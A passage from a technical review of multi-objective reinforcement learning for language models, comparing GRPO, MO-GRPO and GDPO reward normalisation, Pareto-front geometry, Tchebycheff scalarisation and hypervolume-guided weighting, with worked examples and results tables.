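Those numbers go out of date because the covariances depend on what the model currently produces. Two rewards that are uncorrelated at the start may conflict later, for instance once the model has cut the padding from its answers and can shorten them further only by skipping steps.

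Lu and Jiang show how large the total effect can be. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on the MATH-500 problems with the accuracy reward alone, and again with accuracy, clarity and brevity at equal weights. Final accuracy was 0.535 with the accuracy reward alone and 0.359 with all three rewards, while the average response fell from 505 tokens to 113. These were separate runs rather than one run with objectives added midway, but both used the same accuracy reward.

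### Two responses

The paper also includes an example of a prompt with only two likely responses, one good and one bad according to some objective. Each update changes the log-odds of the bad response by $\eta\,(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}})$. If the bad response has the higher combined score, its probability rises with each update until the model produces almost nothing else.

The correct long response and the wrong short one from the table near the start illustrate this effect. With only accuracy and clarity, weighted equally, the correct response scores 1 and the wrong one 0.5, so training favours the correct one. With brevity added and the weighting that gives accuracy 0.25, the wrong response scores 0.125 higher than the correct one. If the model initially gives the wrong response 20% of the time and the step size is 1, the wrong response becomes more likely than the correct one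 at the twelfth update, and its probability reaches 97% by the fortieth.

If $p$ is the probability of the bad response, the covariance between the objective and the combined score is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})\,(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}})$$

In the example, the covariance starts at −0.020, reaches its largest magnitude of −0.031 when the two responses are equally likely, and shrinks to −0.003 by the fortieth update. So a covariance near zero can mean either that nothing is wrong with an objective or that the objective has already collapsed.

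### Declines that the law did not flag

Lu and Jiang recorded the covariances during training and compared them with results on test problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. Its covariance averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterwards, much as the law predicts. Other objectives fit less well. These are results for fixed, equal weights:

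| Objective | Mean covariance with the combined score | Prompts with a negative covariance | Change from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 0.0144 | 0% | +0.77 |
| Helpfulness, IFEval (following instructions) | 0.0003 | 42% | −0.04 |
| Tests passed, MBPP (short programs) | 0.0081 | 0% | −0.14 |
| Coverage, XSum (news summaries) | 0.0004 | 2% | −0.19 |
| Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | −0.0001 | 29% | +0.33 |

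On IFEval, the covariances identified the right objective. On MBPP and XSum, they were almost no help in predicting the loss of length, though programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and summaries from 44 to about 4. The last row shows the opposite error, with a slightly negative covariance despite a large gain.

The paper's explanation is that the law is local and covers only one update at a time. This explanation is incomplete, because a long series of small gains should still add up to a gain. Another likely reason is that the derivation changes the probabilities for each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that reinforces a short correct program for an easy problem may also shorten the programs it writes for hard ones. In addition, the covariances come from training prompts, while the declines come from test prompts.

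The law is therefore more useful for explaining why a new reward disturbs the old ones than for predicting by how much. Lu and Jiang also use it in COVER, a method that adjusts weights automatically.

### Dividing by a shared spread

The pushes in the example came from raw rewards. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, and a new objective changes that standard deviation too. This division keeps the signs of the pushes the same, but every old reward counts for more or less than before.

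Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how closely GRPO's advantage $A$ follows each reward. For a plain sum $R$ and a very large group of responses, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, R)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R}$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the reward and of the sum. The numerator is the push from the covariance law with every weight set to 1. If a reward with a standard deviation of 1 is alone, its correlation with the advantage is 1. Add an independent reward with a standard deviation of 5, and the old reward's correlation drops to 0.20 while the new one gets 0.98. Nobody chose this balance. It follows from the units in which the new reward happens to come.

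*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that when rewards conflict, their negative covariance can shrink the shared denominator towards zero and turn noise into large advantages. Suppose accuracy and brevity have equal weights, and three responses are correct and long while a fourth is wrong and short. All four get the same total. If a minor formatting reward then adds 0.01 to the wrong response, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 1.73 and each correct one −0.58.

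The division also removes distinctions between groups. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses per group and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response passes neither check, the other might pass one, for totals of 0 and 1, or both, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so a response that passes both checks gets no more reinforcement than one that passes only one. Totals of 1 and 2 also produce these advantages. (The figure is 0.71 rather than 1 because the paper's standard deviation has $G-1$ in the denominator.)

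Within a group, responses with equal weighted sums always get equal advantages, as *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves.

### Normalising each reward separately

Both MO-GRPO and GDPO reverse the order of the two operations. They compute an advantage for each reward within the group and only then add the advantages:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - m_k}{s_k}, \qquad A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

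Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group. MO-GRPO, from September 2025, uses this formula as is, with every weight set to 1. GDPO, from January 2026, allows other weights and then normalizes $A$ over the whole batch of prompts by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps the advantages from growing as objectives are added. When Liu and colleagues omitted this step, some runs failed to converge.

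With totals of 0 and 1, the two responses still get −0.71 and 0.71 before the batch step, but with totals of 0 and 2 they now get −1.41 and 1.41. If three responses score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, each has a total of 1. All three advantages are then zero, as under GRPO, because the second reward is one minus the first and the two normalised rewards cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues mistakenly claim that these advantages would be non-zero.

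*LightningRL* (2026) finds that separate normalisation leaves far fewer pairs of responses in a group with nearly equal advantages. Random noise would also make the advantages more distinct, so the method has to be judged by the models it trains.

Regardless of the results, it is useful that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves its normalised version unchanged. The team that counted security warnings with a coefficient meant for tokens would have avoided its problem, because tokens and warnings would have carried equal weight whatever the coefficient. But the method also discards whatever the designer meant by choosing a small coefficient. If length should matter less than correctness, the designer has to write that into the weights $w_k$. As with the group-relative length formula of Kimi Team and colleagues, a group where one program has a single warning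 and the rest have none gets the same normalised rewards as a group where that program has five.

### Tests of MO-GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The readability reward varied more, so GRPO mostly optimised that. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B began to answer in English, which scored high on the readability measure. An AI judge preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% when it was trained with MO-GRPO.

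In translation into Chinese with the same model, 14.7% of outputs were not in Chinese before training, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. The team then added a hand-written rule that gave every non-Chinese output a large penalty. With this rule, the share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. The rule removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage, but the team could add it only after noticing the failure, which MO-GRPO had mostly avoided without it.

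In another test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept those values throughout training. Dividing by a fixed standard deviation is the same as choosing a fixed weight, and this method did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalising within every group, but warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text and that using values from the wrong kind makes training unstable.

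### Tests of GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. The first was calling software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correctness and a reward of 0 or 1 for format. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps, five times each, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it got the format right in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% accuracy with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and it got the format right almost equally often with both.

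They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a simpler way to distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then never learned the format and scored 0% on it.

For maths, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the results were:

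| Model | Accuracy before / GRPO / GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

Both methods drastically shortened responses and reduced accuracy on these hard problems, though GDPO reduced it less. Across all five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one, so the paper's statement that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO is a little too strong as a claim about accuracy.

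The better control of length may arise because separate normalisation penalises a failure more when failures are rare. If one of 16 responses is too long, its length advantage is −3.75, compared with about −1 if half are too long. GRPO weakens this signal whenever correctness also varies within the group. By contrast, SAW, the automatic weighting method of He and colleagues, gives a pass-or-fail reward less weight as its pass rate approaches 100%.

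*Two is better than one* (2026) reports an independent comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B that changed only how the advantage was calculated. Accuracy stayed near its peak through training with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down with the simple combination.

### Correlation remains

Separate normalisation puts every reward in the same units, but it doesn't stop the rewards from pulling on each other. Ichihara and colleagues show that with $K$ rewards and equal weights, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

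$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{1 + Z_i}{\sqrt{K + Y}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of the reward's correlations with the other rewards, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each gets $1/\sqrt{K}$ and the influence is exactly equal. Otherwise it usually isn't.

In the invented example, when accuracy and clarity are the only rewards, each has a correlation of 0.75 with the advantage. When brevity is added, accuracy's correlation drops to 0.40, while clarity's is 0.74 and brevity's is 0.29. Accuracy loses almost half its influence because it conflicts with brevity, even though all three rewards have the same normalised spread and the same weight.

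The third task of Liu and colleagues comes close to a real test of adding an objective. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs with a reward for passing tests and a reward for staying short, and then trained it again from the start with a third reward for programs that run without errors. They report no change to the weights of the first two. These are averages over their four coding benchmarks:

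| | GRPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 60.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| Responses too long | 12.3% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Programs with errors | 21.0% | 14.2% | 19.6% | 12.8% |

The new objective, avoiding crashes, improved by about seven points under both methods. Under GRPO, compliance with the length limit got worse. Under GDPO, it held steady on average, but the share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks and GDPO lost its lead over GRPO. A program that crashes also fails its tests, so one would expect the crash reward to raise the share of tests passed. One possible reason it didn't under GDPO is that separate normalisation gives the new reward a full share of the advantage even in groups where few programs crash. The differences are small and the paper doesn't report repeated runs for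 this task, so they could partly be due to chance.

When two rewards conflict strongly, giving them equal influence can leave both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions with a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. With MO-GRPO, both scores barely changed, which the researchers call the optimal behaviour when both rewards matter. With GRPO, the reward model's score rose and the length score fell. A developer who would accept somewhat longer answers in exchange for better ones might prefer the GRPO result.

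### Priorities remain

GDPO leaves the weights to the developer, but Liu and colleagues found that weights give poor control when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In the maths runs, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. To protect correctness, the team lowered the length weight and kept the correctness weight at 1. Length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses from the 7-billion-parameter model by at most 1.3 points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25.

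A hand-written rule worked where reweighting had failed. It gave a short response the length reward only if the response was also correct. With this rule, GDPO reached 57.7% on the AIME, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its responses were over the length limit. GRPO with the same rule reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its responses were over the limit. The rule also made the weights more useful, because lowering the weight of length now had a steady effect.

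*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of annotated training logs, draws a similar lesson from four failed attempts at GDPO-style training. None beat a simpler baseline that rewarded other objectives only when the answer was correct. The first attempt normalised five rewards separately, and the log attributes its failure to dilution. That fits the formula above, which gives a correlation between correctness and the advantage of 0.71 with two uncorrelated rewards and 0.45 with five. The evidence is thin, because one of the other runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. But any method that gives each reward equal influence by default will reduce the most important reward's share whenever an objective is added, unless the developer raises that reward's weight or adds a condition.

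## Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot select

In the maths runs of Liu and colleagues, weights gave poor control because the reward for brevity was much easier to earn than the reward for correctness. Lu and colleagues' second objection to fixed weights, a more basic one, is that a weighted sum "provably fails" to cover the parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. If so, there are trade-offs that a developer can't get with any weights.

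### Why no weighting picks an outcome in a dent

With two objectives, each outcome that a model could reach is a point on a graph, with the reward for one objective on the horizontal axis and the reward for the other on the vertical axis. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Equal weights give a line that falls at 45 degrees, and more weight on the horizontal objective makes it steeper. Larger sums lie on parallel lines further out, so maximising the sum means sliding the line outwards to the last position where it still touches an outcome. Any outcome it touches there is the best for those weights, and all the others lie behind the line. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane.

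So a weighted sum can select an outcome only if some such line passes through that outcome with no other outcome in front. An outcome in a dent has no such line, because it lies behind the segment that joins two other outcomes, and any line through it leaves at least one of those two in front.

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and safety, in that order, and a model can respond to a risky question in three ways. A full answer scores A = (1, 0), a refusal scores B = (0, 1), and a partial answer that removes some of the risk scores C = (0.4, 0.4). All three are on the Pareto front. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, their weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so C loses under every weighting. If C were (0.6, 0.6), it would win whenever $w$ lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

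Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) treats it as a known defect, and Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examine the standard technique of tracing a front by trying many weightings. For reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues rely on two surveys. The older one, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each have a different mineral, and the third has both in smaller quantities. The owner may prefer the third because it serves clients with different interests, even though no pair of prices per kilo would make it the most valuable.

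The newer survey, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), also uses the term *convex hull* for the outcomes that score highest under at least one weighting. The hull is always part of the Pareto front. Here the front is A, B and C, and the hull is only A and B.

### A coin toss fills the dent

If the model can choose at random, giving A half the time and B half the time, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Any mixture that gives A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also beats C on both. C is then no longer on the Pareto front of average outcomes, so nothing is lost when the weighted sum does not select it.

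The same trick works for any two outcomes. If one model has average rewards $\boldsymbol{u}$ and another has $\boldsymbol{v}$, a service that sends each request to the first with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise to the second has average rewards

$$\lambda\,\boldsymbol{u} + (1-\lambda)\,\boldsymbol{v}$$

Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 covers the whole segment between the two outcomes. A developer who has trained both models can reach any point on the segment without further training, but must keep both in service. When all such mixtures are available, the set of achievable outcomes has no dents.

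The model doesn't need to act randomly, because the averages are taken over many prompts. It could always give full answers to one half of the risky questions and always refuse the other half. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from White (1982), in which a system repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two yields more of both rewards than always choosing the third, provided a reward one step later counts more than half as much as an immediate one.

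Both surveys state this exception for randomised policies. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions; for a language model, it is the probabilities from which the model samples its responses. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the outcomes on the hull are enough whenever randomised policies are acceptable, because mixing policies with neighbouring outcomes on the hull produces the rest of the front. Hayes and colleagues make the same point, and *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives an equation in which the front and the hull are identical for randomised policies. The proof that Lu and colleagues appeal to therefore holds for deterministic systems, but language models normally sample their responses.

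### The theorem and its assumptions

Roijers and colleagues use mixtures that pick one policy at random at the start and follow it throughout. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for policies that sample each action from probabilities that depend only on the current state. (This Lu is not the lead author of the work on dynamic weights.) Policies that sample this way are closer to a language model, which samples each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far.

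The set of average outcomes is convex if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, the steps continue forever with later rewards counting for less, and the policy may choose actions with any probabilities in any state. Convex means that the set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Every outcome on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some weighting, possibly one that gives certain objectives zero weight.

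The proof starts from a policy that isn't optimal for any weighting. Changing its probabilities in one state may improve one objective only by worsening another, but small changes in several states can move its average outcome in any direction, including one that improves every objective. Lu, Herman and Yu repeat such changes to trace the straight line between any two outcomes. They give a second proof based on older work on constrained decision problems.

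Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why weighted sums often find only a few of the possible trade-offs. First, most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which in the paper's setting sit at the corners of the outcome set. Second, the weights that would select anything between the corners would have to be set too precisely to find in practice. In the example, every mixture of A and B has a weighted sum of 0.5 when $w$ is exactly 0.5, so (0.5, 0.5) scores the same as (0.9, 0.1). At $w = 0.51$, the best policy is already to give A every time.

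Adding a term that rewards randomness, such as the entropy of the action probabilities, rounds the flat stretches of the Pareto front, so that each weighting has a single best outcome, which shifts gradually as the weights change. The term distorts the original problem if it is too strong. On a simulated one-legged robot, performance after training fell when the term's strength was raised to 0.8.

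GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model has much the same effect. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, and ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards. With $w = 0.51$ and the *DeepSeekMath* penalty weight of 0.04, the best policy gives A about 60% of the time, B 36% and C 4%. With the weight of 0.001 that Lu and colleagues use, it gives A almost always. When the penalty is weak or absent, the best policy again jumps from one corner to the other.

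Lu and Jiang doubt that the theorem helps with language models, because it relies on "strong non-determinism and numerical stability assumptions". Their objection is fair when applied to training. In their own example with two responses, the update pushes the model towards one of them until it produces almost nothing else, unless the two tie, in which case their proportions stay where they started. But both assumptions concern whether training with a given weighting will find a point on the front, so the front has no dent even if they fail.

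Shared parameters limit the theorem's application to language models more seriously. The theorem lets the policy set its probabilities separately in every state, but a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, and a small model may be unable to learn two styles of answer without mixing them. The set of outcomes that a single model can reach might then be non-convex, although choosing at random between two trained models would still fill in the dent.

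Lu and colleagues instead expect dents because sampled responses make the relation between parameters and objectives highly non-linear and non-convex. That relation can be complicated, and training may get stuck because of it, but the set of outcomes can still have no dents. In the theorem, the randomness of sampling is what removes them.

### Averages can hide failures

The coin toss has a flaw if every response has to be both helpful and safe. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), but half the responses are dangerous and the other half are useless. C at least gives every user a response that is partly helpful and partly safe.

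Researchers distinguish two ways of combining rewards here. If $u$ is the function that turns a reward vector into one number, the two quantities are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{r}]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\boldsymbol{r})\big]$$

The left-hand expression, which Hayes and colleagues call scalarised expected returns, averages each reward over many responses and then combines the averages. The right-hand expression, which they call expected scalarised returns, combines the rewards of each response and then averages the results. They point out that a daily commuter might be content to balance cost and comfort over a month, or might want a tolerable balance on each trip. Patients care about the outcome of their own treatment, so the right-hand expression applies to medical decisions.

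For a weighted sum the two are always equal, which makes the distinction easy to overlook. For other functions they can rank the coin toss and C in opposite orders:

| Combining function | C | Coin toss, averages combined | Coin toss, each response combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Product of the two rewards | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |

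Whether one response can make up for another depends on the objective. A company that pays for computing time cares about the average length of responses, so a short one can offset a long one. For safety, an extra refusal elsewhere doesn't make up for a harmful answer.

Where only averages matter, mixing fills the dent and the weighted sum misses nothing. Where each response has to be acceptable, the dent remains and the weighted sum misses C. The usual fix is a hand-written rule that scores each response by the smaller of its rewards or by their product. GRPO can maximise that score like any other reward, and C then scores highest. Rules that count brevity only for correct answers are products of this kind. The geometric argument is therefore a reason to use hand-written rules, one of the two practices that Lu and colleagues criticise.

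Hayes and colleagues warn that non-linear functions cause problems when rewards arrive at many steps, because applying the function to the total rewards gives a different result from applying it at each step and adding the results. Language model training usually avoids this problem by giving each response one set of rewards at the end.

Single responses also can't form a dent when every reward is 0 or 1, which is common. For any response that no other response to the prompt beats, we can give a large, equal weight to each objective it passes and a tiny weight to the rest. Another response can then match its sum only by passing all the same objectives, and if it passed any more, it would beat the first response outright. This means every trade-off on the front can win under some weighting. Lu and colleagues score accuracy, brevity and clarity this way, so in their maths experiments a dent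 could appear only in the averages, where mixing would fill it.

### Tchebycheff scalarisation

A developer who wants C under graded rewards can also use a general formula that has weights but doesn't add the rewards. Tchebycheff scalarisation starts from an ideal point $\boldsymbol{z}$, the best value one could hope for on each objective, and looks at how far an outcome falls short of it. The score to minimise is the largest weighted shortfall:

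$$T(\boldsymbol{r}) = \max_k\; w_k\,(z_k - r_k)$$

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, A and B each fall short by 1 on one objective and score 0.5. C falls short by 0.6 on both and wins with the lower score of 0.3. It wins whenever $w$ is between 0.375 and 0.625. Geometrically, the outcomes with equal scores now form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can reach into a dent.

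Every outcome on the Pareto front is optimal for some choice of Tchebycheff weights, a result that Roijers and colleagues credit to Perny and Weng. Their version also adds a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls. Without that term, an outcome could improve on one objective and still score the same because another objective had the largest shortfall.

The formula doesn't specify whether to average the rewards before or after applying it. If the coin toss's rewards are averaged first, its score is 0.25, which is lower than C's 0.3, so the coin toss wins. If each response is scored first, the coin toss averages 0.5 and C wins. The winner also depends on the ideal point. With the same equal weights, raising the ideal helpfulness from 1 to 1.5 gives A a score of 0.5 and C a score of 0.55, so A now wins.

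The maximum is awkward for training because only the objective with the largest shortfall affects the score, and a small change in the rewards can switch attention to another one. The smooth version, which Lu and Jiang attribute to Lin and colleagues (2024) and include in their comparison of weighting methods, replaces it with

$$T_\mu(\boldsymbol{r}) = \mu \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(z_k - r_k)}{\mu}\right)$$

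Now every objective has some influence, and the one with the largest weighted shortfall has the most. The constant $\mu$ sets how closely the formula follows the maximum. With $\mu$ = 0.1, A and B score 0.50 and C scores 0.37, so C still wins. With $\mu$ = 1, A and B score 0.97 and C scores 0.99, so C loses. The winner changes at a $\mu$ of about 0.6. A large $\mu$ makes the formula rank outcomes almost as a weighted sum would, so it again cannot select outcomes in the dent.

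Tchebycheff scalarisation needs no special training method when it is used on single responses. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) build it into an algorithm that trains a policy together with a network that estimates the policy's future rewards. They prove that, with suitable learning rates, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many samples. The proof guarantees only a *Pareto-stationary* point, from which no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. Such a point can still be some way short of the Pareto front.

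Adding an objective to this formula requires one more weight and one more ideal value, while a weighted sum needs only the weight. The weights can stay fixed throughout training, so reaching trade-offs in a dent doesn't require automatic weighting.

### Does changing the weights during training help?

Lu and colleagues argue that weights which change during training let the final model approximate trade-offs that fixed weights cannot reach. For single responses, the idealised update from the covariance law suggests otherwise. Each update multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is its combined score, and then rescales. Whatever the current weights, the scores of A and B add up to 1, while twice the score of C is 0.8. The rescaling cancels in the following ratio, so each update changes it by a constant factor:

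$$\frac{p_C^2}{p_A\,p_B} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-0.2\,\eta}\;\frac{p_C^2}{p_A\,p_B}$$

No schedule of weights that sum to one can stop this decline. If the three responses start out equally likely and the step size is 1, C's probability is below 1% after 40 updates.

Changing the weights can still help with averages. A method that raises the weight of whichever objective is behind would favour B when the model gives too many full answers and A when it refuses too often. It could hold the mixture near (0.5, 0.5). Fixed weights would need to be exactly equal to allow that mixture, and even then they would not favour it over any other mixture. The balanced mixture beats C on average, though the method never makes the model produce C. The simpler hypervolume method of Lu and colleagues can't rebalance objectives this way because it multiplies all the rewards by the same factor.

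A better Pareto front in an experiment does not prove that a method has reached a dent. If a model trained with changing weights beats a fixed-weight model on every objective, it also has a higher weighted sum under the fixed-weight model's own weights. The fixed-weight run therefore failed to maximise its sum, perhaps because it stopped too early or got stuck, whereas the geometric argument is about outcomes that fixed weights would not select even if training were perfect. A fixed-weight run can also reach a dent during training, because it passes through many outcomes on its way to the best one, and a developer who saves intermediate versions of the model may find one of them there.

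The argument has even less bearing on new objectives, because it concerns which outcomes a weighted sum can select for a fixed set of objectives. Any outcome that was the sole winner under some weighting still wins after an objective is added if the new reward's weight is small enough. Adding an objective can also make an outcome in a dent selectable. If the team adds a reward for honesty, and C scores 1 on it while A and B score 0, equal weights give C a sum of 0.6 and the others 0.33. Keeping the old weights in the same proportions may still produce a worse balance after the addition, but that comes from the covariances between the rewards and can happen on a front without dents.

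## Weights that follow training progress

Some objectives stop improving before others, and this is a better reason to change weights during training than the shape of the Pareto front, which is a weak one. Once brevity has saturated, the remaining differences in its scores still influence updates that could have improved accuracy. Lu and colleagues therefore want to shift training effort towards the objectives that can still improve most.

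An earlier paper, *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, used the same general idea. Min, Perez-Rosas and colleagues trained models to write counsellors' replies that were fluent, coherent and reflective. They adjusted the rewards during training with bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options gives the best results.

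### What a saturated objective costs

Lu and colleagues' main evidence comes from the models they trained on one objective each, where brevity peaked well before clarity. They also compared these models' output probabilities during training. The accuracy-only and clarity-only models stayed close together, while the brevity-only model moved steadily away from both. The team concludes that accuracy and clarity support each other and that brevity pulls in an "orthogonal" direction. The comparison shows that a model trained for brevity learns to write differently, but it doesn't measure the angle between the objectives' updates.

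Single-objective runs also can't show how much of a combined run's training still goes to an objective whose average reward has stopped rising. A reward that every response in a group earns has no effect on training, so any remaining effect must come from small differences in reward between responses.

He and colleagues use an invented group of four responses to show how such differences can do harm. These scores reproduce their example:

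| Response | Objective almost learnt | Objective just starting | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |

Only response 1 makes progress on the new objective, and GRPO doesn't reinforce it. If the gap between 0.94 and 1.00 is a random fluctuation, training has reinforced noise at full strength. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, still puts response 2 ahead, by 0.84 to 0.32 before the batch step, because it enlarges small fluctuations to the size of real differences.

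The same team also saw a model learn two objectives at different speeds within a single run. They trained a small model to call software tools, giving equal weight to a correctness reward and a format reward. Correctness levelled off around steps 25 to 30, while format started near zero and rose mostly after that. This is slightly surprising, since producing the required fields in the right order sounds easier than choosing the right tool and arguments. The different reward ranges probably explain part of this. Correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so correctness could count for up to six times as much in the equally weighted sum. Fixed weights can therefore be part of why objectives saturate at different times, and better fixed weights might narrow the gap.

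A flat training reward doesn't mean that the model has mastered the objective either. After this kind of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 32.6% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. It still had plenty to learn, but the rewards on the training problems no longer distinguished between its responses.

### Scaling the reward when the front advances

The simpler of the two methods by Lu and colleagues, hypervolume-guided weight adaptation, starts from weights that a person has chosen and never changes them. It keeps a list of the validation results on the current Pareto front. After each training step, it evaluates the model on validation problems and computes the hypervolume contribution $\Delta H$ of the new result. In the next step it multiplies every combined reward by

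$$f = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta H)$$

and adds the new result to the list if $\Delta H$ was positive. A step that doesn't advance the front leads to a factor of 0.5, and a very large advance to a factor near 2. The contribution of 0.03 in the earlier hypervolume example would give 0.545, only 9% more than no advance at all. Reaching a factor of 1 takes a contribution of about 0.35. If all validation scores lie between 0 and 1 and the reference point is zero, that can happen at most twice in a run, because the total hypervolume can't exceed 1.

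The team chose this function after trying four. They needed the minimum of 0.5 because zero rewards made responses longer, less accurate and less clear. An entropy term probably dominated the updates when rewards were zero.

Since $f$ multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, it is in effect a learning rate that depends on validation results. The method doesn't address saturation, because the brevity reward keeps its share of the sum even long after brevity has stopped improving. It also doesn't specifically reinforce the responses that advanced the front, because $f$ applies to the next batch, where it strengthens the push towards good responses and away from bad ones.

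With GRPO, even that effect disappears, because its normalisation cancels any factor common to all the rewards. He and colleagues mention this cancellation and, separately, that the hypervolume factor scales every objective uniformly. Together, these points imply that hypervolume-guided GRPO, as specified in the published algorithm, is ordinary GRPO with fixed weights. The small constant that implementations add to $s$ makes almost no difference. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model is subtracted from the rewards before normalisation, the factor could still have a slight effect, but the penalty's coefficient is only 0.001. Lu and colleagues don't discuss the cancellation. The factor does matter for basic REINFORCE and for RLOO, which compares each response with the mean of the others in its group and doesn't divide by their spread.

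The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems that the team split into training, validation and test sets. The fixed weightings were accuracy-focused (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), balanced (one third each) and efficiency-focused (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), in the order accuracy, brevity, clarity. Each cell below gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the saved versions of the model on that run's Pareto front:

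| Algorithm and weights | Fixed weights | Hypervolume-guided |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
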